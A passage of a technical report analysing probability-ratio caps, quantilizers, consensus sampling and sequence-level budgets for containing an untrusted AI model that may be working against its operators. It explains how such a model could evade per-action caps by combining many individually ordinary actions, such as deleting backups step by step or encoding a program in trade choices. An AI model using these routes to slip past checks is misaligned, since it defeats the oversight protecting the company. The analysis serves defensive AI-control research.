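Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or a good approximation to it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the whole group could miss the hypothesis that matters. Consensus sampling also takes the lowest probability when s = 1, and it has the same drawback that the company gets no script whenever the hypotheses disagree.

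### Good scripts that are as rare as bad ones

A reference distribution can be perfectly safe and still be useless, because the cap rejects unusually good scripts along with unusually bad ones.

Let g be the probability that the trusted model writes a script as good as the untrusted model's best, and let h be the probability that it writes a script that does hidden damage. To run a script that good in every job, the company needs a cap of at least 1/g. A cap of 1/g allows hidden damage in up to h/g of the jobs. The table assumes h is 1 in 100,000.

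| Trusted model writes a good script | Cap needed | Damage allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10 | 1 job in 10,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 job in 100 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 100,000 | No useful limit |

A reference distribution is both safe and useful when it produces good work much more often than hidden harm. This seems likely for database maintenance, where a decent model will sometimes write an excellent script. It is much less likely for proofs or designs beyond the trusted model's ability, which are the tasks where people most want a stronger model.

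Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator approved by the American standards agency NIST. It seemed the most elegant option, but they say it was later found to contain a deliberate backdoor for the National Security Agency. A committee that accepted only what several independent designers might have proposed would probably have rejected Dual_EC_DRBG, but it would also have rejected a real breakthrough.

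Cohen and colleagues think their proposal to stay close to human behaviour could allow decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance a superhuman system could achieve.

### How much of the work passes

The overlap between the two models determines how much of the untrusted model's work the company can use. For each possible script, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then add these up:

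overlap = Σ min(μ(y), τ(y)).

The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never write the same script. It equals one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

High overlap doesn't make the untrusted model safe. With an overlap of 0.99, the remaining 1 per cent of its scripts could all be damaging. Cohen and colleagues prove that if total variation distance is the only limit on a reward-maximizing agent, the agent raises the probability of only the actions that are best for its reward, even when the reference is perfect. Overlap helps predict how often the company will get a script, but the cap is still needed to limit the harm.

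Vyas and colleagues prove that, with one trusted model and an overlap of o, at least o/(2 − o) of the scripts pass CP-k, provided k is at least log₂(2/o). If the overlap is one half, at least a third of the scripts pass at k = 2, and redrawing until one passes gives a cap of at most 12. If the overlap is 1 per cent, the same calculation gives a cap of about 40,000. With no overlap, no script passes at any k.

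Kalai and colleagues prove a similar result for consensus sampling, in which the company has n models and at least s of them are safe. The result requires the safe models to be a majority. Let Δ be the largest overlap shared by any n − s + 1 of them. Then

chance of abstaining after R rounds ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ.

To see why, suppose two of three models are safe and the third is malicious. Whatever probability the malicious model gives a script, the second smallest of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of the two safe ones. A round returns the script with probability equal to the average of the two smallest, which is therefore at least half the smaller safe probability. The smaller safe probabilities sum to Δ over all scripts, so each round succeeds with probability at least Δ/2.

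If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the company abstains in at most 0.9ᴿ of its jobs, where R is the number of rounds. That limit is 66 per cent with four rounds and doesn't fall below 5 per cent until 29 rounds. The limit on damage would then be 29 in 100,000 jobs, which is still fairly good. However, the overlap between the models on whole scripts may be lower than 0.2.

### Why overlap shrinks with length

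Two models that agree closely on each token can disagree almost completely about a long script. A convenient measure here is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

B = Σ √(μ(x)τ(x)),

where the sum is over possible tokens x. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most B. If the tokens are independent, B for a whole script is the product of the values for its tokens. With B at most 0.95 for each token, the overlap over 100 tokens is therefore at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

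The same conclusion doesn't follow from an overlap of 0.95 per token, because B can be larger than the overlap. Depending on how the models differ, the overlap over 100 independent tokens can be as low as 0.6 per cent and is at most 88 per cent.

- Suppose each model gives 5 per cent of its probability to tokens the other never uses. Both models could have written a script only if it avoids all such tokens, so the overlap is 0.6 per cent. Raising k doesn't help, because the trusted model would never write the other scripts.
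- Suppose the models choose between the same two tokens at every step, one with odds of 52.5 to 47.5 and the other with the odds reversed. The overlap is then about 62 per cent. With k = 3, roughly 95 per cent of scripts pass the ratio test.

A company can therefore tolerate many small differences in its models' token preferences much more easily than a few tokens that only one model would use.

The choices in real text also depend on one another. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model tends to continue in the style a text has already adopted. Suppose one model indents with tabs in 90 per cent of its scripts and another does so in half, and both keep to one style throughout each script. If the models are otherwise identical, their overlap is 0.6 however long the script is. Even so, Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation of their method.

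### Measurements of overlap

Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate halves of a large collection of web text, using the same method for both. For each token, they report the base-2 logarithm of one over the overlap. This averaged 0.508 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for models with 350 million, which correspond to overlaps of about 0.70 and 0.85.

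Research on speculative decoding provides more recent figures. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) restates the standard result that the average probability of the large model accepting a drafted token equals the overlap between the large model and the draft model at that point. Published acceptance rates can therefore be used to measure overlap, provided the researchers used the exact acceptance rule and drew the tokens at random.

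Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, using drafting models with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of 500 maths problems. With a drafting model from the same family, the average overlap between the two models was about 0.92 on the 100 problems for which Meng reports it.

| Models compared | Text | Overlap per token |
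|---|---|---|
| Two of 125 million parameters | Web text | about 0.70 |
| Two of 350 million | Web text | about 0.85 |
| 1.5 and 7 billion, same family | Maths reasoning | 0.92 |
| 1.5 and 7 billion, same family | Words such as "wait" and "however" | 0.79 |
| 1.5 and 7 billion, different families | Words such as "wait" and "however" | 0.44 |

Meng found no decline in per-token overlap over the first 12,000 tokens. It was slightly higher in the second half of each answer, partly because the later text contained more numbers and symbols, which are easy to predict. But the overlap for a whole text still shrinks as differences accumulate. At 0.92 per token, the overlap over 1,000 independent tokens would be at most 4 per cent.

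The last two rows may matter more than the average. Words like "wait" and "however" often mark the points where a model reconsiders its approach, and the models' predictions differ most on these words. If the stronger model does better because it changes its approach at the right times, a ratio test will tend to reject the scripts that show this advantage.

Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, reports a much lower average acceptance rate, 0.54, between two older models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The rate ranged from 0.52 on maths to 0.57 on chat. These figures measure overlap imperfectly, because they average over the drafting model's top few candidates instead of random draws, but they suggest that the kind of task makes some difference.

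None of these pairs included a model trained hard on a flawed proxy or one working against its operators. Such a model would probably overlap less with a trusted one, so the figures in the table are best read as what a company might get when its model has neither problem.

### Ways to lose less

The simplest remedy is to ask for less text. Kalai and colleagues note that overlap comes more naturally when the format limits the answer, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Suppose the company replaces its 300-token scripts with a form that has ten settings. If B is 0.95 for each token or setting and the choices are independent, the overlap is at most 60 per cent for the form and one in 4.8 million for the script. The form also greatly limits how clever the untrusted model's answer can be.

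Another option is to make the models more alike. In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained all the models with the same random noise, which made their pictures more similar without showing either trusted model the pictures it wasn't supposed to see. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving one model several different sets of instructions, or training large models to stay close to a small, trusted one. But they also say that models are more likely to fail independently if different groups train them in different ways. Greater similarity gives the company more scripts but also makes a shared fault more likely.

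They also suggest restricting the reference distribution to the small model's valid answers. If the task is to prove a theorem, for example, the reference would be the small model's distribution over valid proofs, however rarely it finds one. This helps when a program can check validity. But it has the same weakness as a strict threshold. If one in 100,000 of the small model's answers is valid, harmful answers that are also valid can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

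#### Merging the models token by token

Vyas and colleagues' other rule, CP-Δ, avoids abstention by merging two models into one. In their language experiment, they took the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, then scaled the results up to add to 1. The merged model predicted text slightly better than either original did. Its average loss (lower is better) was 3.16 against 3.20 for the larger pair, and 3.78 against 3.87 for the smaller pair. So requiring agreement between two similar models needn't reduce quality, but the experiment didn't pair a stronger model with a weaker one, where the stronger model's best work could be lost.

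Scaling up loosens the cap because it makes each token likelier by a factor of one over the overlap, and these factors multiply. At 0.228 bits per token, the total passes 16.6 bits after about 73 tokens, and the cap then no longer limits a one-in-100,000 harm. This matters less for copyright, because the chance that a safe model reproduces a particular text by accident falls by about 3.2 bits with each token, much faster than the cap rises. But a script doesn't become less likely to omit a backup step just because it is longer.

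*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which merges the models more flexibly. It mixes their log-probabilities and adjusts the weights at each token so that the text so far stays about equally likely under both. A passage that only one model has memorized would upset this balance. In the paper's printed examples, CP-Fuse wrote reasonable text and copied much less than CP-Δ. The later *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) also combines three models and discusses the assumption that different models' training data contain different protected works.

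This design is sensible for two honest models with different memories, but riskier if one may be malicious. Equal likelihood under both models doesn't limit how much likelier the merged model makes a text. Mixing log-probabilities also gives the untrusted model more influence than taking the smaller probability does. Suppose the untrusted model skips the backup 90 per cent of the time, the trusted model skips it once in 100,000 times, and the company merges them at that single choice. Taking the smaller probability gives a skip rate of about 10 in 100,000, while an equal mix of log-probabilities gives about 940 in 100,000.

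#### Never abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It starts with R rounds of ordinary consensus sampling. If every round fails, it keeps the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

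The paper proves that the risk is at most

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ,

where Z is the chance that a single round succeeds and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R. That is reasonable only if Z isn't tiny. With Z = 0.1, it takes 110 rounds to bring (1 − Z)ᴿ below 1 in 100,000, and the first term has by then reached 110 in 100,000. With Z = 0.001, it takes about 11,500 rounds, and the first term exceeds 11 per cent. The paper also assumes that most models are safe and lets the number of models grow along with the number of rounds, so even the first case would require at least 110 models.

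With only a few models, the fallback can do real damage. Suppose the company has two safe models that hardly overlap and a malicious one that always writes the same damaging script. After four failed rounds, if the safe models wrote at least two of the four outputs, the two closest to acceptance will normally be theirs. But in one case out of nine, the malicious model wrote three or more. The damaging script is then one of the two closest, and the fallback selects it because the malicious model gives it a probability of 1, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained.

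When most models were safe in the paper's simulations, the new method returned an answer from a safe model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary consensus sampling. But the 20 per cent figure counts abstentions as failures, and ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it used a safe model about 72 per cent of the time. These figures also don't measure how much harm got through, since a malicious model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would have written too. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities, so the results are at best weak evidence about real attacks.

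A company that knows which model it trusts can avoid abstaining more safely, by replacing each rejected script with one from that model.

### Models that reason before they answer

For a model that reasons first, the probability that the ratio test needs is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the script:

μ(y) = Σ μ(z) · μ(y|z),

where z is a line of reasoning and μ(y|z) is the probability of writing y after it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) stresses that this differs from the probability that the model would write y without reasoning, so the company can't just switch the reasoning off and read the number. Nor can it add up every term, since, as *Why Reasoning Matters?* (2025) notes, there are far too many possible lines of reasoning to list.

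One way around this is to apply the ratio test to the reasoning and the script together. The cap still holds for the script, as it did for images when Vyas and colleagues tested them by their paths. But almost nothing would pass. If two models have an overlap of 0.92 per token, they would share less than one part in 100 billion of their probability over 8,000 independent tokens of reasoning.

Sampling is more promising. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) expresses the probability of an answer as an average over lines of reasoning, so the company can estimate it from a sample, but it has to be careful about which lines it includes. Suppose 1 per cent of the untrusted model's lines of reasoning lead to a particular damaging script and the rest never do. If the company gets this script and then checks 100 new lines of reasoning, there is a 37 per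 cent chance that none of them leads to it. In that case, the script would look almost impossible for the untrusted model to write, and it would pass the test.

The company can fix this by including the reasoning that actually produced the script:

1. Draw a line of reasoning and a script y from the untrusted model.
2. Draw more lines of reasoning from the same model. Let M be the average probability of y over all these lines, including the original one.
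3. Draw lines of reasoning from the trusted model, and let T be the average probability it gives y after them.
4. Accept y with probability 2ᵏ · T/M, or with certainty if this is more than 1.

The cap then holds exactly, even with rough estimates. The chance of drawing a particular set of lines from the untrusted model and then y is the probability of the lines times the probability of y after the original line. Any line in the set was equally likely to be the original, so on average we can replace the probability of y with M. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels M and leaves at most 2ᵏ · T. Since T equals τ(y) on average, the chance that a single draw returns y is at most 2ᵏ · τ(y), the same as for CP-k.

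Rough estimates lead the company to reject some good scripts. If only one in 1,000 of the trusted model's lines of reasoning leads to a particular harmless script, a sample of 100 will include such a line less than 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, T is close to zero and the company rejects the script. The company can reject fewer good scripts by sampling more reasoning, but this takes more computation for every script it tests.

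Short answers make the estimates easier because many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses extra computation to approximate a model's distribution over final answers, and reports better results on maths and programming benchmarks. It also warns that comparing exact strings can split support for one answer among its different wordings. Two models may write scripts that carry out the same database steps, yet almost never write the same script. If each model instead filled in a form listing the steps, and a fixed program turned the form into a script, matching steps would count towards the overlap.

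## Do limits on single actions hold over long tasks?

So far the company has judged each script by itself. An AI agent with a longer task, such as moving a database to new machines, might take 1,000 actions over several days, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. A ratio cap on every action limits harm well if a single action does the damage, but poorly if the damage takes a combination of actions.

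### When risks add and when they multiply

Suppose no action is more than c times as likely as it would be under the trusted model in the same situation. Suppose also that the trusted model's next action does damage with probability at most ε, whatever has happened before. Each of the agent's actions then does damage with probability at most cε. The chance that at least one of T actions does damage is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

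P(damage) ≤ T · c · ε.

With c = 4, ε = 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 actions, the limit is 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the trusted model alone. Longer tasks are riskier for both, but the first limit remains four times the second.

This only works if ε holds after any history, and an ordinary test of the trusted model wouldn't establish that. Suppose the trusted model saves its backup in a folder labelled "temporary" in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and when it later comes across such a folder, deletes it unchecked in 1 of 100 cases. It then destroys a backup in 1 of 100,000 tasks. An agent that can take each action at most 4 times as often as the trusted model can mislabel the folder in 4 of 1,000 tasks and delete it in 4 of 100 cases, so it can destroy a backup in 16 of 100,000 tasks. The cap applies to each action and the damage takes two, so the risk can rise 16-fold, rather than the 4-fold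 the company might have expected.

Longer combinations of actions are much worse. Suppose the company keeps ten backup copies, and the trusted model deletes an old copy in a quarter of its actions. Losing one copy is harmless, but losing all ten is a disaster. In a task of ten actions, the trusted model deletes every copy about once in a million runs. The agent may take an action up to four times as often as the trusted model, so it can delete a copy at every step and destroy all the backups, even though no single deletion is unusual.

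In general, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given what came before. If every factor in the product can be c times as large as under the trusted model, then

P(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ cᵀ · τ(a₁, …, a_T).

For c = 4 and ten actions, cᵀ is 1,048,576. After nine actions, the limit gives no protection against a harm that the trusted model does once in 100,000 tasks.

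The exponent is the number of actions the damage needs, which may be far smaller than the length of the task. Suppose damage requires two unusual actions, each with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 under the trusted model after any history. A task of 1,000 actions contains 499,500 pairs. Summing over these pairs limits the probability of damage to about 0.5 per cent for the trusted model and 8 per cent for an agent with a cap of 4. The second limit is 4² = 16 times the first, even though the task is long. So per-action caps are fairly useful against harms that take two or three unusual actions, but nearly useless against harms that an agent can assemble from many ordinary ones.

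### Capping each action or the whole plan

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A simple game from the online discussion of quantilizers helps explain why. The agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and the reference distribution is uniform. A ⅛-quantilizer names a random number above 0.875.

If the agent plays twice, it can quantilize each game separately and name two numbers above 0.875. The reference produces such a pair only 1 time in 64, and all the hidden harm might lie on these pairs, so the agent's expected harm could be 64 times the reference's. Alternatively, the agent can treat the two numbers as one plan and pick at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5. The worst-case factor then stays at 8, but the average score per game falls from 0.94 to 0.83.

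The table extends this to 100 games.

| Games | Average score, quantilizing each game | Worst-case factor | Average score, quantilizing the plan | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.94 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 64 | 0.83 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.94 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 0.55 | 8 |

Naming numbers at random scores 0.5. Over 100 games, quantilizing the plan is therefore hardly better than imitation, while quantilizing each game gives no useful guarantee against harm from combinations. An agent that splits a total cap evenly over its actions does no better. Keeping the total for 1,000 actions at 16 requires a cap of about 1.003 on each action, so a quantilizer can avoid only the worst 0.3 per cent of actions at each step.

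If the hidden harm of a plan is the sum of the harms from each game, the problem disappears. Each game then does at most 8 times as much harm as it does under the reference, and so does the whole plan. But this assumption can fail badly. In an example from the same online discussion, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its reference. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI sells at exactly the right minutes, that program is a dangerous AI. Each trade was only twice as likely as under the reference, so someone who assumed that harms add up would conclude that the trading AI is at most twice as harmful as the coin.

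A quantilizer that scores each minute's trade on its own wouldn't write that program, because its choices don't depend on what the file will contain. An external cap gives less protection here. Under a ratio test with k = 1, the untrusted model chooses every trade itself, and each one passes. It can use its few bits of selection for any purpose, not just to raise the proxy score as a quantilizer does, and it can accumulate them over many actions.

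### Quantilal control

Quantilal control, a proposal from the same forum, is a middle option between capping each action and capping the plan. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with a limited number of states, where the chance of moving to any next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative. The agent is told only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a reference policy, such as the trusted model's way of acting.

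The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of reward minus η times penalty, where η says how much a unit of penalty matters. We can think of this as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses the penalties. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and let Z_τ(s) be the same share for the reference policy. Then

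Σ Z(s)P(s) ≤ max(Z(s)/Z_τ(s)) · Σ Z_τ(s)P(s) ≤ max(Z(s)/Z_τ(s)).

As with a quantilizer, the worst case puts all the penalty where the ratio is largest, so the agent should maximize

average reward − η · max(Z(s)/Z_τ(s)).

The ratio now compares time spent in states instead of probabilities of actions, which helps with the ten backup copies. If the state records how many copies are left, and the trusted model spends a millionth of its time with none, then a policy with a largest ratio of 4 spends at most 4 millionths of its time with none. This limit holds even though ten ordinary deletions would remove every copy. The agent can delete freely while there are plenty of copies but has to hold back as they run out, which is roughly what a sensible person would do.

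Computing such a policy isn't much harder than ordinary planning. With the usual discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some best policy depends only on the current state. An algorithm can find the guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the author later noted that the same is true of finding an exact policy. Unlike in ordinary planning, the policy may have to act at random, since a predictable agent can end up spending too much time in one state.

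But the penalties still have to add up over time, and each can depend only on the current state. This is a form of the assumption that costs are independent, so the theorem doesn't cover the share-trading program unless the state includes the whole file. The number of possible files doubles every minute and passes a billion after 30 minutes, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states doesn't help. The theorem also assumes that the rules of the environment are known. Its author left three problems for later work: learning the rules, seeing only part of the state, and handling continuous states.

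For the company, the method is most promising where a short list of facts about the database, such as the number of copies, who has access and which programs are running, captures most of what could go wrong. Someone has to choose those facts, and the guarantee covers damage that nobody listed only if that damage changes at least one of them.

### A few bits at a time

The copyright literature has the same difficulty with repeated prompts. Vyas and colleagues call a model "near access-free" if, on every prompt, it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce any given output as a safe model trained without the protected work.

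Aloni Cohen (who did not work on the silent-teacher experiment) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) that this gives no guarantee over many prompts. For any collection of training data and any k above zero, some model meets the definition with pure coin tosses as its safe model, yet lets a user recover the entire collection word for word with probability above 99 per cent. The user follows a fixed list of prompts and needs no prior knowledge of the data. The number of prompts is polynomial in the length of the data and in 1/k, so a smaller k only slows the copying.

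For example, suppose k = 1 and the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit. The other model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of the training data. It always gives that bit and the safe model gives it half the time, so the ratio of their probabilities is 2, the most the definition allows. With k = 0.1, the other model can give the right bit only about 53.6 per cent of the time, but a user who asks for each bit several thousand times and takes the majority answer will almost always get it right.

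Only a contrived model would behave like this, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. That offers some reassurance to someone worried about accidental copying, but much less to the company, which wanted a cap because its untrusted model might be working against it.

Kalai and colleagues state that their bounds for consensus sampling apply to one prompt at a time and that repeated calls can leak more and more information. They also note that their definition of an unsafe output doesn't cover harm that arises from several interactions. At 2.3 bits per prompt, the limit for four rounds, a whole card number from their image experiment could leak over 29 prompts.

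Cohen's alternative applies to whatever the user finally produces, however many prompts that took. One way to meet this standard is differential privacy, a method of training with added randomness that limits the influence of any single training item. Including an item can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small extra probability, where ε is the privacy setting. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148. Because the limit applies to the trained model, it covers anything that anyone later does with the model, including asking it a million questions.

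Some caps do hold over any number of interactions, but this one compares the model with a copy trained without one item. It would limit the damage from one bad script in the training data, but wouldn't help if the model had learned to skip backups because the reward favoured fast scripts throughout its training. Cohen's result also requires that each protected work influenced at most one training item. He thinks careful people could assemble tens of thousands of such items, but calls it hopeless for the amount of data needed to pre-train a large model.

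### What a cap on whole sequences would need

For an agent that acts step by step, the company could keep a running total. Let hᵢ be everything that has happened before action aᵢ. The log ratio for the whole sequence is then

Σ log₂(μ(aᵢ|hᵢ)/τ(aᵢ|hᵢ)).

The database's replies don't appear in this sum because their probabilities depend on what the agent did, not on which model did it, so they cancel. The company adds up the terms as the agent works and stops it before any action that would take the total above k. Any sequence of actions the agent carries out is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be under the trusted model. The probability of any kind of damage is therefore also at most 2ᵏ times what it would be under the trusted model, however many actions the damage takes.

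With k = 3, an agent that is certain to delete a backup copy uses two bits on the first deletion. A second deletion would bring the total to four, so the company stops the agent with nine copies left. The rule would stop the share-trading AI after three minutes. The total can also fall, because an action counts as negative if the trusted model was more likely to take it than the agent was.

Stopping halfway can be dangerous, because a half-moved database may be worse than an untouched one. The company could let the trusted model finish the task, but this weakens the guarantee. The same sequence of actions can then come about in up to T + 1 ways, one for each point at which the trusted model might take over and one in which it never does, and the factor can be as high as T · 2ᵏ + 1. For ten actions and k = 3, that is 81, about ten times the original cap but far below the factor of about a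 million that a cap of 4 on each action allows.

The bigger obstacle is that a long task uses up the budget. If the untrusted model departs from the trusted one by an average of only 0.1 bits per action, it uses up the four-bit budget in about 40 actions. This is the same shrinking overlap between models, but over a whole task. The company could start a new budget for each part of the task, but that is safe only if nothing carries over between parts, and copies deleted in one part are still gone in the next. One participant in an online discussion of mild optimizers suspects that few tasks split into independent parts. Someone replied that tasks could be split approximately and the result corrected with rejection sampling, but nobody in the exchange had worked out how much of the guarantee would remain.

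If the company can do the work on copies of its database, it can use a much simpler design, in which the trusted model carries out the entire task eight times, each on a separate copy, and the untrusted model chooses which result to keep. As with the choice among eight scripts, the risk is at most eight times the trusted model's, but this limit now covers the whole task, however many actions it takes. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, where the trusted model's risk was at most 1 per cent, the limit is 8 per cent. The company has to pay for eight runs, but no combination of actions can push the risk above the limit. This wouldn't work for tasks with effects outside the copy, such as sending emails.

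Someone who can't compute the probabilities could try a betting scheme, which also comes from the online discussion of quantilizers. A second system, the bettor, sees complete records of work, half from the agent and half from the trusted model, and may bet that a record is the agent's. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, so betting on every record in a set E earns ½ · (P(E) − 16 · τ(E)) on average. The agent stays within a cap of 16 if and only if no such bet makes money on average, so the designers can train the agent to keep the bettor from profiting. In practice, this enforces the cap only for patterns the bettor can learn to recognize, so a sequence of trades that looks random to it would go undetected.

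No published system appears to enforce a ratio cap on an AI agent's whole sequence of actions. Little engineering work has gone into even the single-step version, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Developers currently rely on monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole action sequences before it restored limited internal access to a long-running model. Such a monitor sets no ratio cap, but it could flag ten deletions in a row, which a monitor that checks one action at a time would probably pass.
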